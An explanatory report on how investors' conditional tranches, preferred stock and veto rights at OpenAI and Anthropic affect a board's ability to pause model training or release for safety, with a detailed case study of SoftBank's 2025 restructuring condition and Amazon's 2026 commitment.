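# Conditional funding and veto rights held by investors in AI labs

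## How investors fund AI labs and what rights they get

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which the labs pay for largely with investors' money. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, raised $122 billion in a single round in March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had raised $141.1 billion in total by 30 June 2026, according to its prospectus, as cited by the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

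Investors who provide sums of this size often pay in stages, each dependent on a condition, and bargain for rights over what the company may do afterwards. At an AI lab, these terms also affect a pause, meaning a board's decision to delay or halt the training, scaling or release of a model for safety reasons, for weeks or longer. (Scaling means training each new model with more computing power than the one before.) Both labs are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of those affected. The directors are therefore allowed to give weight to safety, but the cost of doing so depends partly on the financing contracts.

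### From term sheet to last payment

In its autumn 2026 round, OpenAI wanted to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation (the price a round puts on the whole company) of $1.4 trillion. Mint's *OpenAI raises $11 billion at $1.25 trillion valuation*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes more than a month of talks with investors.

Funding talks aim to produce a term sheet, a document of a few pages that sets the price, the amount and the main rights. Most of it is not legally binding, except for a duty of confidentiality and, usually, a promise not to seek rival offers for some weeks. It still settles much of the deal, because lawyers draft the full contracts from it. AI stocks fell while OpenAI was negotiating, and the company ended up with a smaller round of up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

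The parties then sign the stock purchase agreement, which states how many shares each investor buys and at what price. It also contains the company's factual statements about its own condition and lists the closing conditions, which are facts that must hold before the investor has to pay. At the closing, the company issues the shares and the investor wires the money. OpenAI had received about $11 billion by 6 November 2026, and Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected the rest within weeks.

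Later closings happen either because further investors join on the same terms, which seems to be what OpenAI's sources had in mind, or because one investor has promised its money in tranches. Tranches are instalments that each carry their own closing conditions. A condition that measures the company's progress, such as its revenue, its computing capacity or a stock market listing, is a milestone. For example, the chipmaker AMD promised to invest as much as $5 billion in Anthropic's shares, with the payments depending on progress in supplying AMD chips and putting them to work. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that cites the final prospectus and has a bot as co-author, reports that AMD paid $2.5 billion when Anthropic went public and that up to $2.5 billion remains conditional.

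If a lab misses a milestone, the investor may refuse to pay, or it may waive the condition and pay anyway, perhaps in return for something else. This choice gives the investor more bargaining power than if it had paid everything upfront.

Some other rights are set out in the company's charter, the founding document it files with its state of incorporation (Delaware for both labs). Before the first closing, the company amends the charter to create the new shares and the rights attached to them. These rights determine who gets paid first in a sale, which company actions need the holders' approval, and whether holders can demand their money back. They pass to whoever buys the shares, and a court can treat an act that breaches the charter as void.

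The investors' rights agreement is a contract between the company and its larger holders. It typically gives them access to financial information, the chance to buy into later rounds, and the right to have their shares registered for public sale. Board seats usually come from the charter or a separate voting agreement, in which the holders promise to vote for each other's nominees. A side letter is a contract with a single investor, and it may include terms that other investors don't have or know about. A breach of any of these contracts normally leads to a claim for damages or a court order, but the company's action may still be valid.

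### Preferred stock, common stock and notes

Founders and employees generally hold common stock, which carries a share of whatever value is left after other claims are paid and, usually, a vote. Venture investors buy preferred stock, which has contractual rights that common stock lacks. The oldest of these rights is the liquidation preference, the sum that preferred holders receive before common holders if the company is sold or shuts down.

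Suppose an investor pays $1 billion for preferred stock that it can convert into 10% of the company's common stock, with a preference equal to what it paid. If a buyer later pays $4 billion for the company, 10% is worth $400 million, so the investor keeps its preferred stock and takes $1 billion. If the buyer pays $20 billion, the investor converts and takes $2 billion. The two choices are worth the same at $10 billion, the valuation at which the investor bought. On these common terms, an investor who bought into OpenAI at a $1.25 trillion valuation would rather have its money back in any sale of the company below that price. The protection also makes late investors more sensitive than early ones, who paid far less, to a down round, which is a sale of new shares at a lower price than in the previous round.

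Large technology companies have often funded Anthropic through a different instrument, the convertible note, which is debt that can turn into shares on stated terms. Until a note converts, its holder is a creditor and ranks ahead of every stockholder. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, of which $94.3 billion was a non-cash loss from changes in the value of financing agreements, mainly notes that became more valuable as the company did.

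When a company lists its shares, its preferred stock normally converts into common stock, which ends most of the rights described above. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files to sell shares to the US public, describes five classes of common stock and no preferred stock.

### Blocking an action and commanding one

Under Delaware law the directors run the company. Stockholders elect directors and vote on a few fundamental matters, but they cannot instruct the board to launch a product. Preferred investors also have consent rights, or protective provisions, which require the approval of preferred holders or their director before the company can take certain listed actions. These usually include selling the company, issuing shares that rank above existing ones, amending the charter to the holders' disadvantage, and borrowing beyond a set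 amount. Holders can use these rights to block an action or to demand something in return for approving it.

A right to command lets an investor oblige the company to act. For example, a redemption right lets an investor make the company buy back the investor's shares. The power to elect most of the board is an indirect right to command. Investors don't hold that power at OpenAI or Anthropic, where it belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), respectively.

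An investor's veto can block a lab's actions but cannot order it to train a model. This gives the investor little power over a pause, which consists mostly of not doing things. A board can decline to start a training run without issuing shares, selling assets or amending the charter, so an investor with an ordinary list of consent rights has nothing to refuse. Some lists also cover approval of the annual budget or a material change in the business. A board that cut its research plan in half might then need consent for the new budget, but a refusal would leave a dispute about what the company should do and would not itself start the run.

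The veto is more likely to matter later, if a paused lab runs short of money and has to sell shares on worse terms. The sale would probably need the investors' approval, and they could ask for a change of course before giving it. A conditional tranche gives its holder another kind of influence, because the investor keeps its money if the lab misses the milestone.

Commercial contracts can entitle an investor to payments even when its shares give it no say in the company. Amazon's Anthropic shares carry no votes, and Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, which draws on the October filing. Yet Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services through April 2036 and must pay any shortfall. Zinner cautions that the existence of such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure the company.

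### Who funds the labs, and where each stands

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026 and began trading on Nasdaq the next day. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the offering had closed. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) puts the public offering at $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received about $91.6 billion before costs. Seven technology companies (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and TSMC Partners) bought a further $26 billion of Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as the public's Class A stock but no general vote.

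OpenAI is still private going into December 2026. By June it had filed confidentially for a listing (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). US rules let a company submit a draft prospectus for private review and publish it shortly before marketing the shares. OpenAI later postponed the listing. In November, an interviewer asked its president, Greg Brockman, whether it would be ready in 2027, and he answered "I think so" (The Standard, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027*, 2026).

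Amazon agreed in March to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across most kinds of work. SoftBank had earlier made part of its 2025 investment depend on OpenAI's recapitalization, which replaced capped profit rights with ordinary equity and was completed in October 2025.

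| Lab | Investor | Instrument | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | Notes and stock, $13 billion since 2023; up to $15 billion more in $5 billion tranches tied to computing capacity (NDTV Profit) | Notes converted at listing (Zinner); tranches conditional in the October filing |
| Anthropic | Google | Convertible notes and Class N stock | Bought about $10 billion of stock at listing; $10 billion of conditional financing remains (Zinner) |
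| Anthropic | AMD | Stock purchases tied to chip milestones | $2.5 billion paid; up to $2.5 billion conditional (Zinner) |
| Anthropic | Public investors | Class A common stock | $93.5 billion offering, closed 20 November (Nairametrics) |
| OpenAI | Amazon | Equity, $50 billion | $35 billion conditional on a listing or AGI; no listing yet (The Straits Times) |
| OpenAI | NVIDIA, SoftBank | Equity, $30 billion each | Agreed in the March 2026 round (The Straits Times) |
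| OpenAI | Coatue, T. Rowe Price and others | Equity, up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion | About $11 billion paid by 6 November (Mint) |

NDTV Profit reports a 12% cap on Amazon's stake in Anthropic, while Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% of the outstanding stock after the listing. Either the cap covers something narrower than all outstanding stock, or it no longer applied by then.

xAI, Elon Musk's lab, no longer raises money as a separate company. It merged with SpaceX, and Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) describes one backer, the Saudi company Humain, whose $3 billion stake in xAI was due to become SpaceX equity. SpaceX itself listed in June 2026, so its investors hold shares in a public company with a rocket business attached.

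The evidence for these terms is uneven, and Anthropic's are better documented. Its October filing included 33 exhibits, among them the charter documents, an investors' rights agreement and five financing agreements with Amazon Web Services, Broadcom and Google. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) notes that all seven drafts of the prospectus are on EDGAR, the US securities regulator's public database.

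However, large parts of the commercial agreements are redacted. The missing items include the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the capacity units tied to Amazon's, and several conversion prices (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Outsiders can therefore see that a milestone exists but cannot work out how long a pause would have to last before Anthropic missed it.

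The charter of OpenAI's for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, is a public record in Delaware. OpenAI's draft prospectus is confidential, and what is known about its recent financing terms comes mainly from company announcements and press reports, some of which disagree. For example, *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reports that the company first sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion, while Bloomberg reported $1.4 trillion.

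### Three depths of pause

Investors' leverage over a pause depends on how long the lab can operate without their money, which varies with how extensive the pause is.

When a lab delays a finished model by weeks or months, it has already spent the training money and must keep paying for chips and staff. It still sells its existing models, so its revenue grows more slowly but does not necessarily fall. The effect can show within a quarter. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter of 2026 from the previous quarter, and thezvi attributes part of the slowdown in growth to models that compared poorly with rivals' in practical use. He also mentions seasonal demand, so the figure is suggestive at best. A delay of this length creates little need for new money unless it overlaps a funding date or a planned listing.

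Halting a training run saves less cash than expected because the lab has usually reserved the computing capacity in advance, as Anthropic has in its contract with Amazon. The lab can use the idle chips to serve customers, which may raise revenue for a time if demand exceeds capacity. The halt harms the lab later, when its next model is delayed or never arrives.

Anthropic could probably stop scaling for a year without asking investors for more money. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, and Zinner reports that it expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and private sale. Together that is roughly $249 billion, not counting what it has earned, spent or borrowed since June. Of its contractual commitments, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from 30 September. Third-quarter revenue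 was about $17 billion, which would bring in $68 billion over a year if it held steady.

Several such years would be harder to manage, because Anthropic's commitments total about $895 billion. Nearly all of that is for computing and infrastructure, and more than 90% is due after that first year. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said on listing day that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems are safe, and that the listing had strengthened it financially. The cash figures support his statement about the company's finances.

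OpenAI has published no comparable account of its cash. It was earning $2 billion a month in March 2026 and had spoken of spending more than $1.4 trillion on physical infrastructure over the coming years. In the autumn it had to accept less money than it sought, and a year without scaling could further delay its listing, and with it Amazon's $35 billion. OpenAI would probably need its investors' goodwill sooner than Anthropic.

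## SoftBank's 2025 condition that OpenAI restructure

OpenAI's best-documented conditional tranche came from SoftBank Group, a Japanese investment company led by Masayoshi Son. The contract is private, but its main terms appear in SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), issued a day after signing.

### What SoftBank agreed to pay

On 31 March 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI Global, LLC, then OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary. The deal valued the subsidiary at $260 billion before the new investment (pre-money). Newspapers quoted $300 billion, which includes the full $40 billion.

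The first closing, in April, was for $10 billion. The second, due in December, would be for up to $30 billion if OpenAI Global had completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025, and $10 billion if it hadn't. SoftBank allowed for completion in early 2026 "in certain circumstances", which it did not describe. The recapitalization requirement was a closing condition but not a milestone, because it concerned OpenAI's financial structure and not its progress.

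SoftBank planned to spend $30 billion of its own money and syndicate another $10 billion, meaning other investors would take up that part of the deal. If OpenAI met the condition, each dollar from a co-investor would reduce the amount SoftBank had to provide. If OpenAI missed it, SoftBank would provide only $10 billion itself, and co-investors' money would be added to that. Yoshimitsu Goto, SoftBank's chief financial officer, confirmed to an analyst in August that without the reorganization, outside syndication would go ahead as planned and only SoftBank's own amount would shrink, according to SoftBank Group's *FY25Q1 Global Conference Call Q&A* (2025).

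The press usually reported that the deal would fall from $40 billion to $20 billion, and Goto gave the same figures in May on SoftBank Group's *SFTBY Q4 2024 Earnings Call*. The syndication rule makes $20 billion the minimum. The table combines the release with the planned split in SoftBank Group's *Toward the ASI Era* and the final figures in SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

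| $ billion | Planned, condition met | Condition missed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, first closing | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| SoftBank, second closing | 22.5 | 10 | 22.5 |
| Co-investors, both closings | 10 | 2.5, plus up to 10 | 11 |
| Total | 40 | 20 to 30 | 41 |

OpenAI therefore stood to lose between $10 billion and $20 billion by missing the deadline. The exact loss would have depended on whether the co-investors still wanted to invest in a company that had failed to restructure, which SoftBank's release did not oblige them to do.

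OpenAI Global was a limited liability company with no ordinary shares to sell, so SoftBank first bought "convertible interest rights", claims that could turn into shares of a new company once OpenAI met the condition. Those shares would be convertible preferred stock with a 1x liquidation preference, equal to what SoftBank had paid. If OpenAI went public, the preferred stock would automatically convert into common stock.

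### Who would receive the profits

A waterfall is an agreed order for paying out a company's profits or the proceeds of its sale. Money goes to the first group until that group has received its full entitlement, and whatever is left goes to the next.

In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit arm controlled by its nonprofit, a structure it described in a December 2024 post. Investors and employees had a capped share of profits, and the rest was to go to the nonprofit.

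A simplified example with invented numbers shows what changes when ordinary stock replaces capped returns. Suppose one investor puts in $1 billion, its return is capped at ten times that amount, and only the investor and the nonprofit have a claim on payouts. If the company pays out $4 billion over its life, the investor gets all of it. If the company pays out $300 billion, the investor gets $10 billion and the nonprofit gets $290 billion.

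Suppose the investor and the nonprofit swap those claims for stock, with 30% for the investor and 70% for the nonprofit. The nonprofit does better if the company has modest success, because it gets $2.8 billion of a $4 billion payout, where before it got nothing. The investor does far better if the company becomes enormous, getting $90 billion of a $300 billion payout instead of $10 billion.

SoftBank's published condition, a recapitalization of the waterfall, concerned how OpenAI divided its profits. AP's *OpenAI Reverses Course, Says Its Nonprofit Will Continue to Control Business* (2025) similarly reported that the restructuring would give shareholders stock and remove a cap on profit for some investors.

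News reports often described the condition more loosely. Invezz (2025), for example, wrote that SoftBank might cut its total if OpenAI failed to "fully transition to a for-profit structure". SoftBank added to the confusion in August, when an analyst asked whether the $30 billion depended on OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit entity. Goto answered yes, and then spoke of "the reorganization". This wording is misleading because OpenAI Global was already a for-profit company, and because it suggests that the nonprofit had to give up control.

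Nothing SoftBank has published required that. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and a week later Goto called the plan "exactly as we had originally envisioned it", as Narioka and Yang (2025), in *SoftBank Group Posts First Annual Profit in Four Years*, reported. He had a motive to reassure SoftBank's shareholders, and when SoftBank signed, OpenAI's only public plan would have taken control away from the nonprofit, so his "originally" is open to doubt. The payment is better evidence. SoftBank paid in full after a recapitalization that kept the nonprofit in charge. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now known, still chooses almost the whole board through a special share of Class N stock, according to a July commentary in Fortune (2026). (Anthropic uses the same label for shares with no general vote.)

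The contract is private, so some uncertainty remains about its conditions. SoftBank referred in its annual report to "certain closing conditions including" the recapitalization, so there were others. SoftBank could in principle have had a condition about control and waived it, though nobody involved has suggested this.

The published terms of SoftBank's investment contain no condition about training runs, model releases or technical progress. If OpenAI's board had halted all training in April 2025 and still finished the recapitalization by December, the company would have been entitled under those terms to the full second payment. Purchase agreements often let an investor refuse to close if something has seriously damaged the company since signing. If SoftBank's contract had such a clause, it might have argued that a long halt counted as serious damage.

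The recapitalization could still affect a later pause, because it changed what investors gain from growth. An investor at its cap has no financial reason to care whether the company grows further, but a stockholder gains from every increase in value, and continued scaling is meant to produce the largest increases. The size of this effect depends on how close investors were to their caps. Those who bought recently at high prices were probably far from theirs, so the change may have mattered little to them.

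The move to a PBC also changed the board's duties. In its December 2024 post, OpenAI complained that the old structure kept the board from directly considering the interests of its funders. PBC directors must weigh those interests, though safety terms obtained by the attorneys general of California and Delaware limit how far they can do so.

### From the December plan to the December payment

OpenAI had chosen to restructure before SoftBank made it a condition. Reuters reported the idea in September 2024 (*OpenAI outlines new for-profit structure in bid to stay ahead*, 2024). That October, OpenAI raised money from investors who reportedly obtained the right to ask for it back if the company did not restructure.

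On 27 December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to turn its for-profit company into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would hold shares and hire its own staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. OpenAI gave fundraising as its reason, writing that investors wanted to back the company but at this scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Reuters reported that the plan would remove the nonprofit parent's restrictions on the company.

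SoftBank signed three months later, and it and its co-investors made the first payment on 15 April 2025. SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 initially put in $8.5 billion but had reduced its share to $7.5 billion by the end of May as other investors took part.

On 5 May, five weeks after the SoftBank agreement, OpenAI dropped the part of its plan that moved control to the PBC. The nonprofit would keep control of the business and become a large shareholder (OpenAI, 2025). Bret Taylor, who chairs the nonprofit's board, attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and the offices of the two attorneys general. Chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the capped-profit structure had made sense when it seemed one AGI effort might dominate, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors. He said OpenAI would instead have "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

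OpenAI therefore dropped its planned change in control but kept the change to how returns would be distributed, which was the part SoftBank's condition covered. Goto said the full $40 billion investment would go ahead if OpenAI carried out the plan that year.

The restructuring still needed the agreement of others, including Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor. On 11 September the two companies had only a non-binding memorandum, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025). Taylor put the nonprofit's future stake at more than $100 billion and wrote that work with the attorneys general was continuing.

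Verdict, citing The Information, reported that SoftBank's board approved the remaining $22.5 billion in October on condition that OpenAI complete a restructuring that would allow it to eventually go public. OpenAI completed the recapitalization that month. SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank reportedly finalizes OpenAI investment with $22.5B cash infusion* (2025) reports that Microsoft's stake fell from 32% to 27.5%.

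SoftBank paid the $22.5 billion on 26 December 2025 and declared its commitment fully satisfied. Its holding in OpenAI came to about 11%. Co-investors had put in $11 billion, $1 billion more than planned.

The condition is no longer in force, and SoftBank has no funding left to withhold under the 2025 agreement. SoftBank has since promised another $30 billion, which it is paying in scheduled instalments subject to "customary closing conditions" (SoftBank Group, *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026).

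The preferred stock from 2025 is presumably still outstanding, since only a listing converts it automatically and OpenAI has not listed. Vedomosti's *OpenAI будет готова к IPO в 2027 году* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president named no listing date in November 2026. The preferred stock's liquidation preference is worth little for now, because SoftBank bought at a valuation of $300 billion and OpenAI sold shares at $1.25 trillion this autumn. OpenAI has issued more stock in between, so the valuation below which SoftBank would do better to take its money back is somewhat above $300 billion, but OpenAI would have to lose most of its value to fall that far.

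SoftBank would still notice a pause quickly because it revalues its OpenAI stake every quarter and reports the change as a profit or loss. By November 2025, a Jefferies analyst quoted by Invezz thought SoftBank's share price had come to follow its exposure to OpenAI.

### How much the condition mattered

The best evidence that the deadline put pressure on OpenAI is the amount of money involved. A loss of $20 billion would have equalled ten months of revenue at the rate OpenAI had reached by March 2026, and the company was smaller in 2025. OpenAI itself linked the restructuring to its funding when Taylor wrote in September that the recapitalization would let the company "raise the capital required to accomplish our mission". OpenAI finished the restructuring about two months before the deadline, and SoftBank paid five days before the end of the year.

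The deadline may also have influenced Microsoft and the attorneys general, since the date was public in SoftBank's release. OpenAI needed their approval and stood to lose billions after that date, so they could ask for more as it approached. It's hard to tell whether they did. Microsoft ended up with a smaller percentage, although it could have gained in other terms. Neither OpenAI's announcement in May nor Taylor's statement in September mentions SoftBank or a deadline, but a company in the middle of negotiations has good reason not to draw attention to its time limit.

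OpenAI announced the restructuring three months before SoftBank signed, which is evidence against SoftBank's condition having caused it. OpenAI said it was making the change because large investors wanted conventional equity. This suggests that any investor of this size would have asked for something similar, as the October 2024 investors apparently had. Without SoftBank's condition, OpenAI would still have needed the recapitalization to raise its next round.

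SoftBank's funding did not determine who would control OpenAI. OpenAI reversed its position on control while it could still lose the second payment. The attorneys general, who had no financial interest in that payment, could delay or oppose the conversion.

The price also mattered. In August 2025 Goto told analysts that SoftBank would invest in December at the same valuation as in April, whatever happened in other rounds. By then the press was reporting a possible sale of employees' shares at a valuation of $500 billion, and SiliconANGLE later reported a $6.6 billion sale of existing shares at that valuation.

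SoftBank's $22.5 billion bought about 7.5% of OpenAI at a $300 billion valuation, a stake worth $37.5 billion at the new $500 billion valuation. If OpenAI had missed the condition, SoftBank could have invested $12.5 billion less, but it would have given up stock worth about $21 billion.

SoftBank therefore had strong reasons to want the condition met, or to allow more time if it wasn't. It had spent months preparing to pay, and SiliconANGLE lists the sale of a $5.8 billion stake in NVIDIA, the sale of $4.8 billion of T-Mobile stock and a loan of $11.5 billion against its shares in the chip designer Arm. SoftBank called OpenAI its most important partner in the same release that contained the condition, and was building data centres with it through a joint project called Stargate.

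OpenAI could in theory have let the deadline pass and sold the same stock to others for more, but only if new investors were willing to value the company at $500 billion with its profit caps still in place. The buyers in the share sale probably expected the caps to be removed, so the price they paid is weak evidence of what OpenAI was worth without the change.

SoftBank's condition probably affected the timing of OpenAI's restructuring more than its terms. OpenAI already planned to restructure, and the condition gave it a deadline. The most contested question, who would control the company, went to the regulators.

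This episode shows little about how such a condition works when the company's value is falling. Suppose OpenAI's valuation had dropped to $150 billion by December 2025. SoftBank would have owed $22.5 billion for a stake worth about $11 billion. A missed deadline would have saved it money, so it would have had no reason to grant extra time. An investor with a fixed price and a condition holds something like an option, and the condition becomes a serious threat when the investor would rather not pay.

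### A similar clause tied to model progress

Suppose SoftBank had kept the same amounts but changed the condition, paying $30 billion if OpenAI released a model that passed an agreed capability test by 31 December and $10 billion otherwise.

Unlike the recapitalization condition, which left the board free to pause, this one would make a pause expensive if it delayed a release past the deadline. If OpenAI's safety staff found a dangerous flaw in the model on 1 December and needed six weeks to fix it, the delay would cost between $10 billion and $20 billion. A six-month pause that began in February and ended in time for a December release would cost nothing under the clause. The board would be under the most pressure in the last weeks before the deadline, when it would also be receiving the final test results.

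The clause would also change who could delay the payment. In 2025 OpenAI had to satisfy Microsoft and two attorneys general, who were outside the company and whose own income did not depend on SoftBank's payment. With a model condition, the people most likely to delay the payment would be OpenAI's own safety researchers, many of whom would own stock in the company, and the directors who listened to them.

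The investor could waive the condition, as it could have in 2025. Its decision would depend on how other investors interpreted the pause. If they saw a short delay to fix a known fault, the share price would probably stay above the fixed price and the investor would still want to buy. If they thought the lab had fallen behind its rivals, the share price could drop below the fixed price. The pause would then break the condition and give the investor a reason to enforce it, and the lab would find it harder to replace the money.

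The board could still decide to pause, and a lab with enough cash could accept the loss. But a missed payment would turn a vague cost to stockholders into a definite sum. Directors who favored release could cite that sum, and those who favored waiting would have to explain why the risk justified losing it.

Some features of SoftBank's agreement would soften the effect. OpenAI was guaranteed $10 billion even if it missed the date, and the provision for early 2026 allowed for some delay. A model clause could include a similar extension for cases where the lab held back a release for safety reasons. It could also reduce the payment gradually, so that a six-week delay cost much less than a year-long one.

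Investors can reasonably object to a safety extension because a lab whose model was late or worse than promised could claim it was being careful, and an outside investor would have trouble telling the difference. Confirmation from an independent evaluator with access to the model and no stake in the payment would address much of this concern. The lab and investor would need to choose the evaluator before signing, because they are unlikely to agree on one once they are disputing a missed deadline.

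Of OpenAI's known funding terms, the AGI condition on Amazon's $35 billion comes closest to a requirement for model capability. But a public listing would also satisfy Amazon's terms, so OpenAI could collect the money without a more capable model.

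## Payment in instalments and what a pause does to it

By 31 July 2026, Amazon had paid all of the $50 billion it promised OpenAI in February, without waiting for OpenAI to list, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026). Amazon's quarterly filing showed payments of $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second and $21.3 billion after 30 June. The Straits Times' description of $35 billion as conditional was correct in March but is now out of date, and a pause can no longer cost OpenAI this money.

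The $35 billion is still a useful case because part of the contract is public. Amazon and OpenAI set out the terms in a letter of 27 February, *Equity Commitment* (Amazon, 2026), and Amazon filed a redacted copy with the US securities regulator.

### When the money falls due

An investor that promises money for later has to agree with the company on what will make it due. The simplest trigger is a date. Early in 2026, SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI in three equal payments, which it made in April, July and October. CNA's *SoftBank completes final phase of $30 billion investment in OpenAI* reports that SoftBank has now invested a total of $64.6 billion for a 13% stake. Nvidia planned to pay its own $30 billion in three instalments over the year, according to a report by The Information that CNA relayed on 25 February, before the parties had signed. Less is known about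 which of those payments Nvidia has made. Amazon's first $15 billion was due on 31 March, according to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

A pause doesn't change when an instalment is due. If OpenAI had stopped all training in May, SoftBank's July payment would still have been due on schedule, provided the usual closing conditions were met.

The other $35 billion from Amazon had no fixed date. Amazon had to buy all the remaining shares within days of either of two events. The first was a "Mandatory Funding Event", whose definition is blacked out. The second was a planned listing, in which case Amazon had to pay four weeks after OpenAI gave notice or five business days after it published its prospectus, whichever came later. On that timetable the money would normally have arrived before the shares began trading.

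The claim that the hidden event was AGI rests on The Information's report of 25 February, which described terms still under negotiation. Two days later, Amazon's summary referred only to "specified milestones". LiFO's *Amazon*, a Greek article based on the Financial Times, described the alternative to a listing as the launch of an innovative product. The parties may have kept, softened or replaced an AGI test.

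A pause could have delayed either event, because OpenAI might have reached a technical milestone later or put off its listing while investors absorbed the news. In the visible text, OpenAI promised commercially reasonable efforts to keep its other promises to Amazon and to supply an officer's certificate, but it didn't promise to try to reach the milestone or to list. A board that paused would have waited longer for the money but would not have broken the contract by pausing.

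Amazon's terms also gave OpenAI plenty of time. The commitment ran until 31 December 2028, 34 months after signing, whereas SoftBank's 2025 condition gave OpenAI nine months to restructure. Under Amazon's terms, a six-month pause in 2026 would have delayed payment by months, which perhaps would have done OpenAI no harm if it had enough cash to wait.

Amazon could also buy any number of the shares at any time before a listing by giving six business days' notice, even if no triggering event had occurred. The price was fixed at about $687.69 a share ($35 billion divided by 50.9 million shares). In effect, Amazon held an option to buy OpenAI stock at the February price for almost three years, and a duty to buy if the milestone or the listing came first.

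The second-quarter payment of $13.7 billion suggests that Amazon used the option. A funding event or a listing would have required it to buy all the remaining shares, and it bought fewer than half. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the parties blacked out some words in that clause, and the letter also allowed a partial purchase where regulators had cleared only some of the shares. Amazon hasn't said why it paid. LiFO reports that neither of the known conditions had been met.

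Someone holding an option at a fixed price usually does better to wait, because the price can't rise and bad news may arrive before they have to pay. Amazon had a reason to pay sooner, because OpenAI buys its cloud services and can buy more with more cash. PYMNTS says those cloud agreements could total $100 billion over eight years. Amazon may also have wanted a larger stake before the listing.

The effect of a pause on this kind of payment depends on what the investor thinks of the pause. An investor that is also a supplier might pay a paused lab early to keep its customer financially healthy. An investor that thought the pause had ruined the lab's prospects would keep its money and wait for 2028.

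Anthropic's conditional funding depends on measures of its business performance. The agreements are Exhibits 4.3 to 4.7 of its October filing. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Zinner puts the conditional funding still outstanding after the listing at $10 billion. It's unclear whether the stock Google bought at the listing counted toward the $30 billion.

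Amazon's money for Anthropic depends on computing capacity. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more, in the same deal as Anthropic's long-term cloud commitment, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*. It bought $10 billion of non-voting preferred stock in the second quarter, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, a Bloomberg article on the October filing, puts Amazon's total at about $18 billion, with up to $15 billion still conditional. NDTV Profit's total of $13 billion is $5 billion lower, the size of one tranche, so it probably leaves out a payment. Amazon was not among the seven companies that bought stock at the listing, and the $15 billion is presumably still outstanding.

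The effect of a pause on Anthropic's progress towards the revenue targets Google set depends on what is paused. Halting training would free chips to serve customers, so Anthropic might reach the targets sooner. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more than it could serve. Holding back a finished model would be worse for the revenue targets, because customers could move to a rival with a better one.

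A halt in training should not affect Amazon's capacity test as long as Anthropic keeps taking delivery of chips. But if the board decided to scale more slowly and take fewer chips, Anthropic would lose the investment and, because of its minimum spending commitment, still owe Amazon for computing it hadn't used. Of the conditions known at either lab, the capacity test bears most directly on a decision to stop scaling, though its unit of measurement is redacted and there could be exceptions for delay.

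The table covers only the instalments that investors agreed in 2026 or had not finished paying by then.

| Investor and lab | Amount | What makes it due | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, OpenAI | $15 billion | Date: 31 March 2026 | Paid |
| Amazon, OpenAI | $35 billion | Amazon's choice, a redacted milestone or a listing | Paid by 31 July (PYMNTS) |
| SoftBank, OpenAI | $30 billion | Dates in April, July and October 2026 | Paid by 1 October (CNA) |
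| Nvidia, OpenAI | $30 billion | Three instalments in 2026, as reported before signing | Unclear |
| Google, Anthropic | $30 billion | Revenue targets, redacted (Rijo) | $10 billion conditional (Zinner) |
| Amazon, Anthropic | Up to $25 billion | Computing capacity for the last $15 billion, redacted | $10 billion paid; up to $15 billion conditional |
| AMD, Anthropic | Up to $5 billion | Delivery and deployment of AMD chips | $2.5 billion paid; up to $2.5 billion conditional (Zinner) |

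### What must still be true on the day

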